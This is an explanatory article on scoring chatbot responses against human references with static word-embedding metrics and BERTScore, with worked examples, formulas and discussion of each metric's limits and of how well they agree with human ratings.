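# Scoring Chatbot Responses with Word Embeddings and BERTScore

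## What it means to score a response against a reference

Embedding-based metrics automatically score a chatbot's response by comparing it with one that a person wrote at the same point in the same conversation. The score rises as the two responses get closer in meaning. To calculate it, a program converts the words of both responses into vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and measures how nearly the vectors point in the same direction. Older metrics use one fixed vector for each word, while BERTScore, introduced in 2019, uses vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence.

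Researchers use such metrics mostly for practical reasons. People judge conversation better than any formula does, but they are slow and cost money. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), pointed out that human evaluations of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to check the effect of each day's changes. Mehri, Choi and colleagues, in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), described much the same situation in chatbot research, and added that human ratings vary, since even one annotator's scores can shift with mood. A metric gives the same score every time it compares the same response and reference, but that score can still be wrong, because resembling a reference is not the same as being a good response.

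### Context, candidate and reference

Scoring involves up to three texts. The context is the conversation so far. The candidate response is what the chatbot generated in reply to it, and the reference response is another reply to the same context, usually from a person. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, treat a metric in its most general form as a function of all three:

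$$f(c, \hat{x}, x) \rightarrow s$$

Here $c$ is the context, $\hat{x}$ the candidate, $x$ the reference and $s$ the score. Some metrics, usually called reference-free, use only $c$ and $\hat{x}$. BERTScore and the older embedding metrics use the reference but leave out the context. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) defines a metric as a function $f(x, \hat{x})$ that returns a number.

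The score depends only on the candidate and the reference, so it would stay the same if the conversation were replaced with a completely different one. The context affects the score only through the person who read it before writing the reference. Human annotators normally read the context and the candidate, then rate how well the candidate serves as a reply. When researchers compare a metric with human ratings, the candidate is therefore the only text certain to have been used in both.

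### Counting shared words

Chatbot researchers borrowed their early reference-based metrics from machine translation and summarisation. These metrics count the words that appear in both the candidate and the reference, and they build on precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the proportion of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate.

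BLEU, the metric of Papineni and colleagues, uses precision. It counts matching n-grams, or runs of *n* words, usually for every *n* from one to four, and averages the results. Each word in the reference can be matched only once. This rule reduces the single-word score of a candidate consisting of "the" seven times from seven out of seven to two out of seven when the reference is "The cat is on the mat". BLEU also penalizes candidates that are too short.

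Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) does a similar job for summaries, but emphasizes recall. It counts shared n-grams, word sequences and word pairs. Banerjee and Lavie's *METEOR* (2005) uses a looser definition of a match. It pairs the words of the two texts one to one, and accepts a pair if the words are identical, share a stem (as "computer" and "computers" do) or are listed as synonyms in a lexical database.

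This kind of counting handles paraphrases badly. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, but only one of its four words matches. "People like visiting places abroad" means something else, yet two of its five words match, and they match as a pair. BLEU and METEOR both score the second candidate higher. METEOR's synonym matching doesn't prevent this, presumably because a synonym list covers only the pairs its compilers included. Counting can also miss changes in word order. If a metric compares runs of no more than two words, turning "A because B" into "B because A" lowers the score very little when A and B are long phrases, even though it swaps cause and effect.

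### Words as vectors

Word embeddings make it possible to score how similar two words are, instead of only checking whether they match. Programs such as word2vec learn a vector for each word from the words around it, so words that tend to appear near the same neighbours get similar vectors. "Foreign" and "imported" can then count as close without a dictionary that links them.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

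$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For instance, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

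Word2vec produces static embeddings, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. Ethayarajh (2019) notes in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that all the senses of an ambiguous word therefore share one vector. So "bank" in a story about a robbery and "bank" in a story about fishing have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

Contextual embeddings give the same word different vectors in different contexts. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector with information from the tokens around it. A network that turns text into embeddings in this way is called an encoder. McCormick and Ryan (2019), in *BERT Word Embeddings Tutorial*, ran BERT on a single sentence that mentions a bank vault, a bank robber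 and a river bank. The vectors for "bank" in "bank vault" and "bank robber" had a cosine similarity of 0.94, while those in "bank robber" and "river bank" had a similarity of 0.69.

The same word can also have different vectors in different sentences. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) took the word "bank" from "he went to a bank to get more money" and from "she swam close to the bank of the river", then searched other sentences for the words with the nearest vectors. The search returned banks that people robbed or kept documents in for the money sentence, and banks with canoes and canals for the river sentence.

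A word's contextual vectors vary much more than they would if the encoder were picking the right sense from a short list. Ethayarajh found that a single fixed vector could account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, on average. Words such as "the" and "of", which hardly have separate senses, were among the most variable. As a result, even an identical word in candidate and reference no longer counts as a perfect match, because each copy's vector also depends on the sentence around it. Ethayarajh also found that the contextual vectors of randomly chosen words tend to point in broadly similar directions. The 0.69 for two unrelated kinds of bank is therefore less surprising than it looks, and a raw cosine is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

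### The similarity assumption

All of these metrics, whether they count words or compare vectors, assume that a good response means something close to the reference. Papineni and colleagues based BLEU on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. This is a sensible starting point for translation, because the source sentence determines what the translation has to mean. In one of their examples, three people translate the same Chinese sentence in quite different words, but in all three versions the army follows the party's orders.

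The context of a conversation limits which chatbot replies make sense, but often only loosely. A chatbot has no source sentence to reproduce, so replies with quite different meanings may be equally good. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

The standard illustration comes from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016). One speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests seeing a movie. The reference response is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The candidate is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The candidate is a reasonable reply, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0.

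Improving the encoder can fix the score in the foreign cars example, but not in the Turing one. "Consumers prefer imported cars" means the same thing as its reference, so a metric that can match paraphrases will correctly give it a high score. The Turing response differs in meaning from its reference because the reference turns the movie down and the candidate accepts it. Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning should therefore score the pair low, which would be correct about their resemblance but wrong about the quality of the response.

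The assumption can also fail when a candidate closely matches the reference. Changing one word of the same reference gives the candidate "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." Eight of its nine words match, but it barely makes sense as a reply to the movie suggestion.

The one-to-many problem should do less damage when the context tightly constrains the reply. If someone asks a shop's chatbot for the opening hours, most good answers will say the same thing, whereas good replies in open-ended small talk can say very different things. Some systems first decide what to convey and then only have to phrase it. That second task is much closer to translation, and Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better there, though they did not test this.

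Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger objection in *MPCEval*, a benchmark for conversations among three or more people. In their view, using BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore implicitly assumes that there is one correct response. That is a fair description when there is a single reference. But a metric can also compare the candidate with several references and keep the best score, as METEOR does. This requires only the weaker assumption that every good response is close to at least one reference. Mehri and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect enough references to cover the possible replies. Experiments are needed to show how much a few extra references help.

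### Comparing a metric with human ratings

The assumption is false in some cases, but it might still hold often enough to be useful. Researchers check this by comparing a metric's scores with human ratings of the same responses. Liu and colleagues did this and got discouraging results. Researchers nearly always measure the agreement with a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when scores are plotted against ratings. For scores $s_i$ and ratings $q_i$, with averages $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{q}$, it is

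$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(q_i - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is the cosine formula applied to the metric's scores and the human ratings after subtracting each list's average. Spearman correlation does the same calculation on their ranks, so it measures only how well the metric's ordering of the responses matches people's. Suppose raters give four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.95. The orders match, so Spearman correlation is 1. Pearson correlation is about 0.84, because the last score is too high for the points to lie on a straight line. Neither coefficient depends on the units, so a metric whose scores all fall between 0.80 and 0.95 can still correlate well with ratings on a five-point scale.

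A low correlation with human ratings may mean that the metric is bad at what it measures or, as Mehri and colleagues observe, that it measures a different aspect of quality from the one the raters had in mind. The second explanation is always possible for reference-based metrics, because they measure resemblance to the reference, while raters usually judge how well a response fits the context.

What counts as one data point matters a great deal. In a turn-level correlation, each response is a point, with its own score and rating. Translation researchers call this the segment or sentence level. In a system-level correlation, each chatbot is a point. Researchers average the scores and the ratings of each chatbot's responses separately, then correlate the averages. A developer needs turn-level agreement to find the bad replies in a log, but system-level agreement is enough to find the best of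 several chatbots.

A metric can correlate much better with human judgments at the system level than at the sentence level. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on Chinese-to-English translations from seven systems. Its Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.964 at the system level, but only 0.331 when they correlated the scores of individual sentences within each system and averaged the results over the systems. Papineni and colleagues had already explained how this can happen. BLEU gives the phrase "East Asian economy" a lower score if every reference uses "economy of East Asia", but over a whole test set such mismatches affect all systems about equally, so they don't change the comparison. Averaging only helps with errors that affect every chatbot alike. If one chatbot has a habit that the reference writers lack, such as answering questions with questions, the metric may give it a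 lower score on every turn, and a larger test set will not correct this.

System-level correlations are also calculated from very few points. One of the datasets that Yeh and colleagues used has responses from only two chatbots. Two points always lie on a straight line, so every metric with a system-level result on that dataset has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

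## Scoring a response with static word vectors

The most common metrics built on static word embeddings are Embedding Average, Vector Extrema and Greedy Matching, as Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues note in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020). *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) classes them as pre-BERT metrics, but researchers still report them. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models to evaluate dialogue, uses Embedding Average and Vector Extrema as baselines.

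All three metrics look up a vector for every word in the candidate and the reference, but they differ in how they turn the two lists of vectors into one number. Suppose the reference has two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the candidate has two, with vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8).

### Embedding Average

Embedding Average represents each response by the mean of its word vectors and takes the cosine of the two means. If the reference has word vectors $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_m$ and the candidate has $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_n$, the score is

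$$\text{EA} = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{r}}, \bar{\mathbf{c}}), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{r}_i, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{c}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{c}_j$$

In the example, the reference's mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the candidate's is (0.7, −0.1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Dividing this by the product of their lengths, 0.50, gives a score of 0.60.

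The idea is older than word2vec. Rus and Lintean (2012), in *A Comparison of Greedy and Optimal Assessment of Natural Language Student Input*, describe it as a typical way to compare sentences with latent semantic analysis, an earlier method of learning word vectors from a collection of documents. This version adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, but the score is the same because the sum and the mean point in the same direction.

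### Vector Extrema

Forgues, Pineau and colleagues proposed Vector Extrema for dialogue systems in *Bootstrapping Dialog Systems with Word Embeddings* (2014). It also gives each response a single vector, but it builds that vector from the most extreme values. For each position $d$, it looks at the entries of all the word vectors and keeps the one furthest from zero, along with its sign:

$$e_d = \begin{cases} \max_i r_{i,d} & \text{if } \max_i r_{i,d} \ge |\min_i r_{i,d}| \\ \min_i r_{i,d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

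Vector extrema reduces the reference and the candidate to one vector each. In each dimension, the method keeps the word-vector entry with the largest absolute value. The score is the cosine of the two vectors. In the example, the reference becomes (1, 1). The candidate's first entries are 0.8 and 0.6, so the method keeps 0.8. Its second entries are 0.6 and −0.8, so the method keeps −0.8. The candidate becomes (0.8, −0.8), which is at right angles to (1, 1), so the score is 0.

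The treatment of negative numbers can greatly change the score. Sai and colleagues describe the rule as taking the maximum in each position. Applied literally, this would turn the candidate into (0.8, 0.6) and raise the score from 0 to 0.99. A public scoring script, *embedding_eval.py*, compares absolute values, as the formula requires. Other programs may follow either rule, so it is worth checking which one they use.

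### Greedy Matching

Greedy Matching never builds a vector for the whole response. It compares words directly, pairing each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averaging the cosines:

$$G(r, c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{c}_j), \qquad \text{GM} = \frac{G(r, c) + G(c, r)}{2}$$

The two directions can give different results, so the final score is their average. The example has four possible pairs, with these cosines:

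| Reference word | Candidate word (0.8, 0.6) | Candidate word (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The best matches are 0.8 and 0.6 for both the reference words and the candidate words. Both averages are 0.70, so the score is 0.70.

Chatbot researchers usually credit greedy matching to Rus and Lintean, who worked on tutoring programs that compare a student's answer with an expert's. But Rus and Lintean treated it as an existing method and proposed replacing it with optimal matching, in which each word can belong to only one pair and the program looks for the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. They measured word similarity with latent semantic analysis and WordNet, a lexical database, because word2vec did not exist yet.

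### Why the three scores differ

The three metrics score the same pair 0.60, 0 and 0.70, mostly because they handle the candidate's second word differently. That word's vector, (0.6, −0.8), points away from the reference word's vector, (0, 1), and their cosine is −0.8.

Greedy Matching ignores this conflict, the −0.8 in the table, because both words have a better match elsewhere. Embedding Average includes it, because for vectors of length 1 the numerator of its score is the mean of all four cosines in the table, which is 0.30. But in the candidate's mean, the first word's 0.6 nearly cancels the −0.8, leaving only −0.1. Vector Extrema drops the 0.6 and keeps the full −0.8. The disagreement in the second position is then as large as the agreement in the first, and they add up to zero.

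Real responses have more words and vectors with hundreds of entries, and the order of the scores can change. In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) applied all three metrics to the same 340 image captions. The average scores were 0.86 for Embedding Average, 0.66 for Greedy Matching and 0.44 for Vector Extrema. Embedding Average probably scores high because averaging many word vectors cancels much of what is particular to each and keeps what they share, so the means of two ordinary sentences lie close together.

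The three metrics have different scales, so a Greedy Matching score of 0.66 is no worse than an Embedding Average of 0.86. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) kept only Embedding Average because earlier work had found little difference in performance among the three.

### What the formulas assume

None of the formulas uses word order. "I told her that you called" and "You told her that I called" contain the same six words, ignoring capitalization, so all three metrics give them a score of exactly 1. BLEU would score them lower because some of their word pairs differ.

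Common words can inflate the score because they make up so much of a sentence. Suppose the candidate and the reference share three common words, and each sentence has one other word that carries its meaning. If the vectors of all five distinct words have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the two meaningful words are unrelated, but Embedding Average and Greedy Matching both give 0.75.

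Vector Extrema is meant to reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues explain that a common word appears in many contexts, which pulls its vector towards the origin, while informative words lie further out. Taking the extremes should favour the informative words. Adding a common word with the short vector (0.1, −0.2) to the candidate in the worked example illustrates this. Vector Extrema stays at 0 because neither new entry is the largest in its position. Embedding Average falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Greedy Matching falls from 0.70 to 0.66 because it gives the new word as much weight as any other, however short its vector.

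This depends on common words having short vectors, which Liu and colleagues present as an intuition but do not measure. It also depends on the program keeping the vectors' original lengths. If it first scales every vector to length 1, the added word becomes roughly (0.45, −0.89) and sets the value in the second position.

Greedy Matching also lets one word match many. BLEU limits repeated matches, which lowers the score of a candidate that is just "the" repeated seven times, but Greedy Matching has no such limit. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", every word of that candidate finds a perfect match. Only the other direction, which matches each reference word to the candidate, lowers the score. Even if "cat", "is", "on" and "mat" all had a cosine of 0 with "the", the average of the two directions would be 0.67.

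Rus and Lintean's optimal matching would prevent this, but it made only a modest difference in their experiments. The task was to judge whether high school students' sentences paraphrased ideal answers from a biology exercise. With latent semantic analysis, optimal matching agreed with human judgments for 64.3 per cent of the pairs and greedy matching for 61.5 per cent. Always guessing "paraphrase" would have agreed for 54.7 per cent. With some of the WordNet measures, greedy matching did as well or slightly better. Rus and Lintean point out that the students and experts used many of the same words, and identical words match perfectly under either method. Open-ended chat has less of this overlap, so the choice of method might matter more there.

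### A measure of topic

Liu and colleagues argue that these metrics are too simple to capture how words combine to give a sentence its meaning. They suggest reading the scores as measures of topicality, or how close the candidate's topic is to the reference's.

Scores based on static word vectors ignore word order and treat a response as a collection of words. Opposites often appear near the same words. For example, people write "I love that film" and "I hate that film" in the same kinds of conversation, so "love" and "hate" can have similar vectors. A metric built from these vectors can detect that two responses are both about films, but it gives little indication that one speaker wants to see the film and the other doesn't.

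In one of Liu and colleagues' Twitter examples, a person writes that they have never felt sadder and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. In the reference response, the other person says they don't mind listening and have all day. The candidate response is "i know, i 'm just so happy for you". Human raters gave it a low score, but the embedding metrics gave it a high one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the metrics scored it highly because it contains the frequent word "i" and because "happy" is close to "welcome", which appears in the reference.

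They also found the opposite error, where the metrics gave a low score to a response the raters liked. After an exchange about how many people a venue holds, the reference is a thank-you for the information about seating and a wish for a great evening, and the candidate is "makes sense. thanks!" Both responses express thanks, but most of the reference's words are about something else.

Results from Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, also fit this reading. The researchers tested systems that turn an instruction, such as one to state a type of food, into a sentence for a restaurant chatbot. Their simplest baseline, which picked a random training sentence written for the same kind of instruction, scored 0.98 on Embedding Average, 0.95 on Greedy Matching and 0.91 on Vector Extrema.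 The best trained system scored 0.99, 0.96 and 0.94. A measure of topic can hardly separate sentences that are all about the same thing. The baseline's high scores were partly deserved, though, because the random sentences also had a BLEU score of 0.81 for runs of up to four words, so much of their wording was right.

If the scores measure topic, they should make it easy to reject a response taken from an unrelated conversation. Sai and colleagues tested this using one reference per context and the cut-off score that worked best on separate data. The three metrics distinguished suitable responses from random ones only 59 to 61 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The scores may still measure topic, but only closeness to the topic of one particular reply, and the one-to-many problem means that suitable replies can differ in topic. Sai and colleagues accept both "I paint in my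 free time" and "I do not have time for hobbies right now" as answers to "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?", but only the first mentions painting.

Liu and colleagues expected vectors learned for whole sentences to work better, and many models now produce such vectors. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) embeds a generated message and the real next message with a modern embedding model, then takes the cosine of the two embeddings. Embedding Average ends with the same step, but here a neural network reads the whole message instead of averaging its word vectors, so word order can affect the score.

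### Choosing the vectors and preparing the text

A score depends on the word vectors as well as the formula. Maluuba's *nlg-eval* (2017), a toolkit that computes all three metrics, downloads ready-made vectors with 300 entries each from GloVe, a method that learns from how often words occur together. *Neural Response Generation with Dynamic Vocabularies* (2017) used word2vec vectors with 200 entries. Two papers can therefore report "Embedding Average" scores that are not comparable.

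Static vectors can also come from newer language models, but their quality depends on the extraction method. *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) tested several extraction methods on analogy puzzles. The best method produced vectors nearly as good as those from dedicated static models, while another, applied to a different language model, scored below 2 per cent. The results don't measure response scoring, but they show that vectors from a newer model are not automatically better.

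Vectors also carry over associations from their training text. Gao and Wan took captions that mentioned a man or boy, made a female version of each, and compared both versions with references that did not mention gender. Greedy Matching gave the male version a higher score in 74 per cent of cases and a lower one in 21 per cent. The average difference was 0.002, too small to notice in a single score. BLEU gave both versions the same score every time.

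Some words have no vector. *Subword Semantic Hashing for Intent Classification on Small Datasets* (2018) lists missing vocabulary and frequent spelling errors as problems with using word embeddings on chatbot data. A program that skips unknown words can miss the most important name or technical term in a response. One remedy is fastText, which builds a word's vector by adding the vectors for short runs of letters. Teaching slides from IVADO (2018), a Montreal research consortium, split "where" into "wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re", with marks for the start and end of the word. A misspelling such as "tomorow" shares most of its pieces with the correct form, so it should get a similar vector.

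Programs also need a rule for candidates with no usable words. In *embedding_eval.py*, Embedding Average and Vector Extrema return 0 if the candidate yields no tokens. Greedy Matching averages an empty list, so its score is undefined, and one undefined score makes the average for the whole test set undefined.

Removing stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "I", might reduce dilution, but Liu and colleagues tested it only for BLEU, where it made the two-word version agree less with human ratings. It is also risky in conversation, because many stopword lists include "not", and a reply such as "I do" may disappear completely. Giving common words less weight is gentler. Rus and Lintean's formula for greedy matching allows word weights, but they set every weight to 1, as did *Machine Reading Comprehension for Answer Re-Ranking in Customer Support Chatbots* (2019).

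Liu and colleagues advise against any overlap between the vectors' training text and the data used in the evaluation, so that the metric stays statistically independent of the task. *Neural Response Generation with Dynamic Vocabularies* instead trained its vectors on the same 5 million examples as its chatbots. The vectors will then cover the slang and names that the chatbots use, but accidental patterns in the text can affect both the chatbots and the metric. If two unrelated words often appear together in that text, a chatbot may confuse them and the metric may score the error as a near match. Training the vectors on separate conversations from the same kind of source would keep most of the vocabulary and avoid the direct overlap.

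## Scoring a response with BERTScore

BERTScore applies Greedy Matching to contextual embeddings instead of static ones. Zhang and colleagues also report the two directions of matching as separate scores, recall and precision, and let users give rare tokens more weight.

### From two texts to one table

The program first splits the reference and the candidate into tokens using the encoder's rules. BERT breaks an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from its vocabulary, so the score still includes rare names, which static vectors can miss. A name split into three or four tokens, though, counts three or four times in the averages. With RoBERTa, the encoder that Zhang and colleagues use for English by default, several spaces in a row also produce extra tokens, so they recommend removing the surplus spaces first.

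Next, the encoder processes each text separately. *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore* (De Langen, 2024) encodes the references in one step and the candidates in another. A reference therefore has the same vectors whichever candidate it is compared with. If the encoder received both texts at once, words in the candidate could change the reference's vectors.

Many encoders accept only a limited amount of text. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 510 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' software cuts off the rest, so anything a chatbot writes after that point doesn't affect the score.

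The program then divides every vector by its length to give it length 1, so the cosine of two tokens is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The program fills a table with these cosines, with one row for each reference token and one column for each candidate token. The largest number in a row marks the best match for that reference token, and the largest in a column marks the best match for that candidate token.

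Recall is the average of the row maxima, and precision is the average of the column maxima. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine in row $i$ and column $j$ of the table. For a reference with $m$ tokens and a candidate with $n$, the formulas of Zhang and colleagues are then

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference has three tokens, the candidate has four, and the cosines are as follows:

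| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Candidate token 3 | Candidate token 4 | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Column maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80. Precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. Reference token 2 is the best match for two candidate tokens, which greedy matching allows.

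F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.774. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores than the ordinary average that Greedy Matching uses, which would be 0.775 here. The difference grows when the two scores are far apart. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 have an average of 0.60 but an F1 of 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the reference "the weather is cold today" and the candidate "it is freezing today". "Cold" and "freezing" have a cosine similarity of 0.796, although a word-counting metric would not match them. "Today" and "is" occur in both sentences but score only 0.913 and 0.858, because the words around them differ. "Weather" has no close counterpart, and its best match scores 0.515. Recall is 0.759, precision 0.820 and F1 0.788.

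Word order now affects the score, but only through the vectors. Shuffling the rows and columns of the table would not change the result of the matching step. "I told her that you called" and "You told her that I called" therefore score below 1 only to the extent that the encoder gives the same word different vectors in the two sentences.

Programs differ in how they calculate BERTScore. Encoders of this kind add a marker to the start and end of each text. De Langen notes that the original software lets ordinary tokens match these markers. De Langen's version prevents such matches by default, and modern-bert-score removes the markers before matching (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*). Modern-bert-score returns an F1 for each response, which the user can average to get an F1 for the whole test set, while de Langen averages precision and recall across the set and calculates F1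 from those averages. If one response has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, the first method gives 0.64 and the second 0.70.

### What precision and recall mean for a response

Recall is high when everything in the reference has a counterpart in the candidate, and precision is high when everything in the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. Suppose someone asks about a shop's hours and the reference is "We open at nine and close at five." The candidate "We open at nine" should have high precision, because the reference contains all of it, but lower recall, because the closing time is missing. A candidate that gives both times and also describes the parking and the café should have high recall but lower precision.

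Recall tends to favour long responses, because an extra token adds a column to the table, and a new column can raise a row's maximum but cannot lower it. This rule is not exact, since the extra token also changes the other tokens' vectors slightly. Precision favours responses that add nothing to the reference. If a chatbot answers correctly and then asks a friendly question that isn't in the reference, precision will probably fall, even if the user would have liked the question.

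An experiment on shortened texts gives some evidence about what recall and precision measure. Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated the texts for grammar and for how well they kept the original meaning. Recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the meaning ratings and 0.29 with the grammar ratings. Precision had correlations of 0.36 with meaning and 0.47 with grammar. F1 came between them on both, with 0.58 for meaning and 0.41 for grammar. It makes sense that recall follows meaning in this task, because the usual fault of a shortened text is leaving something out. The link between precision and grammar is less obvious. Perhaps a misplaced word gets an unusual vector that doesn't resemble anything in a well-formed reference.

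### Giving rare tokens more weight

In the plain averages, "the" counts as much as "freezing". IDF weighting, short for inverse document frequency, gives more weight to tokens that occur in few of the reference texts. If $n_t$ of the $M$ references contain a token $t$, its weight is

$$\text{idf}(t) = \log \frac{M}{n_t}$$

A token that no reference contains would cause a division by zero, so programs add 1 to both counts and use $\log \frac{M+1}{n_t+1}$. With 1,000 references, a token's weight is 0 if it occurs in all of them, 0.69 if it occurs in half, and 6.2 if it occurs in only one.

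If $w_i$ is the weight of reference token $i$, recall becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \max_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}$$

If the three reference tokens in the table have weights 1, 2 and 3, recall is (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.767. This is lower than the unweighted recall of 0.80 because the rarest token has the poorest match. In the weather example, Zhang and colleagues give "the" a weight of 1.27, "is" 1.82, and the other three words between 7.90 and 8.88. Recall falls much less, from 0.759 to 0.753, because the weights give more influence to both the best match ("today") and the worst ("weather").

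Precision needs weights for the candidate's tokens. Both de Langen and modern-bert-score take them from the same table of reference counts, so a token that no reference contains gets the largest weight. If the first three candidate tokens in the example have weights 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth occurs in no reference and has a weight of 4, precision falls from 0.75 to 0.70. This weighting could matter more for chatbots than for translation, because a chatbot can bring up names and subjects that appear in none of the references.

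The weights also depend on the test set. They are the same for all chatbots tested on the same references, so comparing those chatbots is fair, but a response's score can change if the references for other conversations change. Zhang and colleagues warn that the weights become inaccurate when there are few references. With only one reference, every token in it has a weight of 0, so weighted recall is zero divided by zero, and De Langen's program stops with an error.

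### The conversation is not an input

In the standard calculation, a token's vector depends on the rest of the same response, not on the conversation before it, so the name "contextual embedding" can mislead people who work on chatbots. The usual software has no input for the conversation. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score* and Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, the documentation for another widely available version, both give the text inputs as a list of candidates and a list of references.

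The encoder receives the response without the question, which limits what the vectors can represent, especially for short replies. "By the bank" could answer a question about where someone moored a boat or where someone parked before withdrawing money. A person who reads the question knows which bank is meant, but the encoder produces the same vectors in both cases.

*Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics* (2022) addresses a similar problem in machine translation. It places earlier sentences of the reference translation before both the candidate sentence and the reference sentence, runs the encoder, and discards the added sentences' vectors before matching. The same could be done for a chatbot by placing the conversation before both responses. "By the bank" would then have different vectors after a question about a boat than after one about money. This would not solve the one-to-many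 problem, however.

### The original test on translation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on data from WMT18, the 2018 edition of an annual machine translation conference. The data covered 149 systems and 14 language directions: English to and from Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. People had scored individual translations, and each system also had an overall human score.

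Zhang and colleagues evaluated the metrics on single sentences using Kendall correlation, which depends on how often the metric and the human scores rank two translations in the same order. BERTScore's F1 did better than BLEU in all 14 translation directions. It reached 0.550 against BLEU's 0.415 from German to English, and 0.264 against 0.178 from Chinese to English. It also did better than RUSE in all seven directions into English, although RUSE was trained on human ratings of earlier translations and BERTScore was not. These are clear improvements, but at a correlation of 0.264, the metric and the human scores still disagree a lot about individual sentences.

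For whole systems the gains were smaller, mainly because BLEU's Pearson correlation was already above 0.94 in 12 of the 14 directions. F1's correlation was higher than BLEU's in 13 directions, often by a hundredth or two. The exception was Turkish to English, where the correlation was 0.499 for F1, 0.054 for recall and 0.657 for BLEU.

Only five systems translated from Turkish to English, so one odd system could have caused that result. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems for each direction by taking each sentence's translation from a randomly chosen real system. On these, F1 rose to 0.760 for Turkish to English and BLEU fell to 0.586. For this language pair, IDF weighting raised F1 from 0.499 to 0.826 on the five real systems but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.453 on the artificial ones. Over all the translation data, the weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't,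 and Zhang and colleagues left it out of most of their other experiments.

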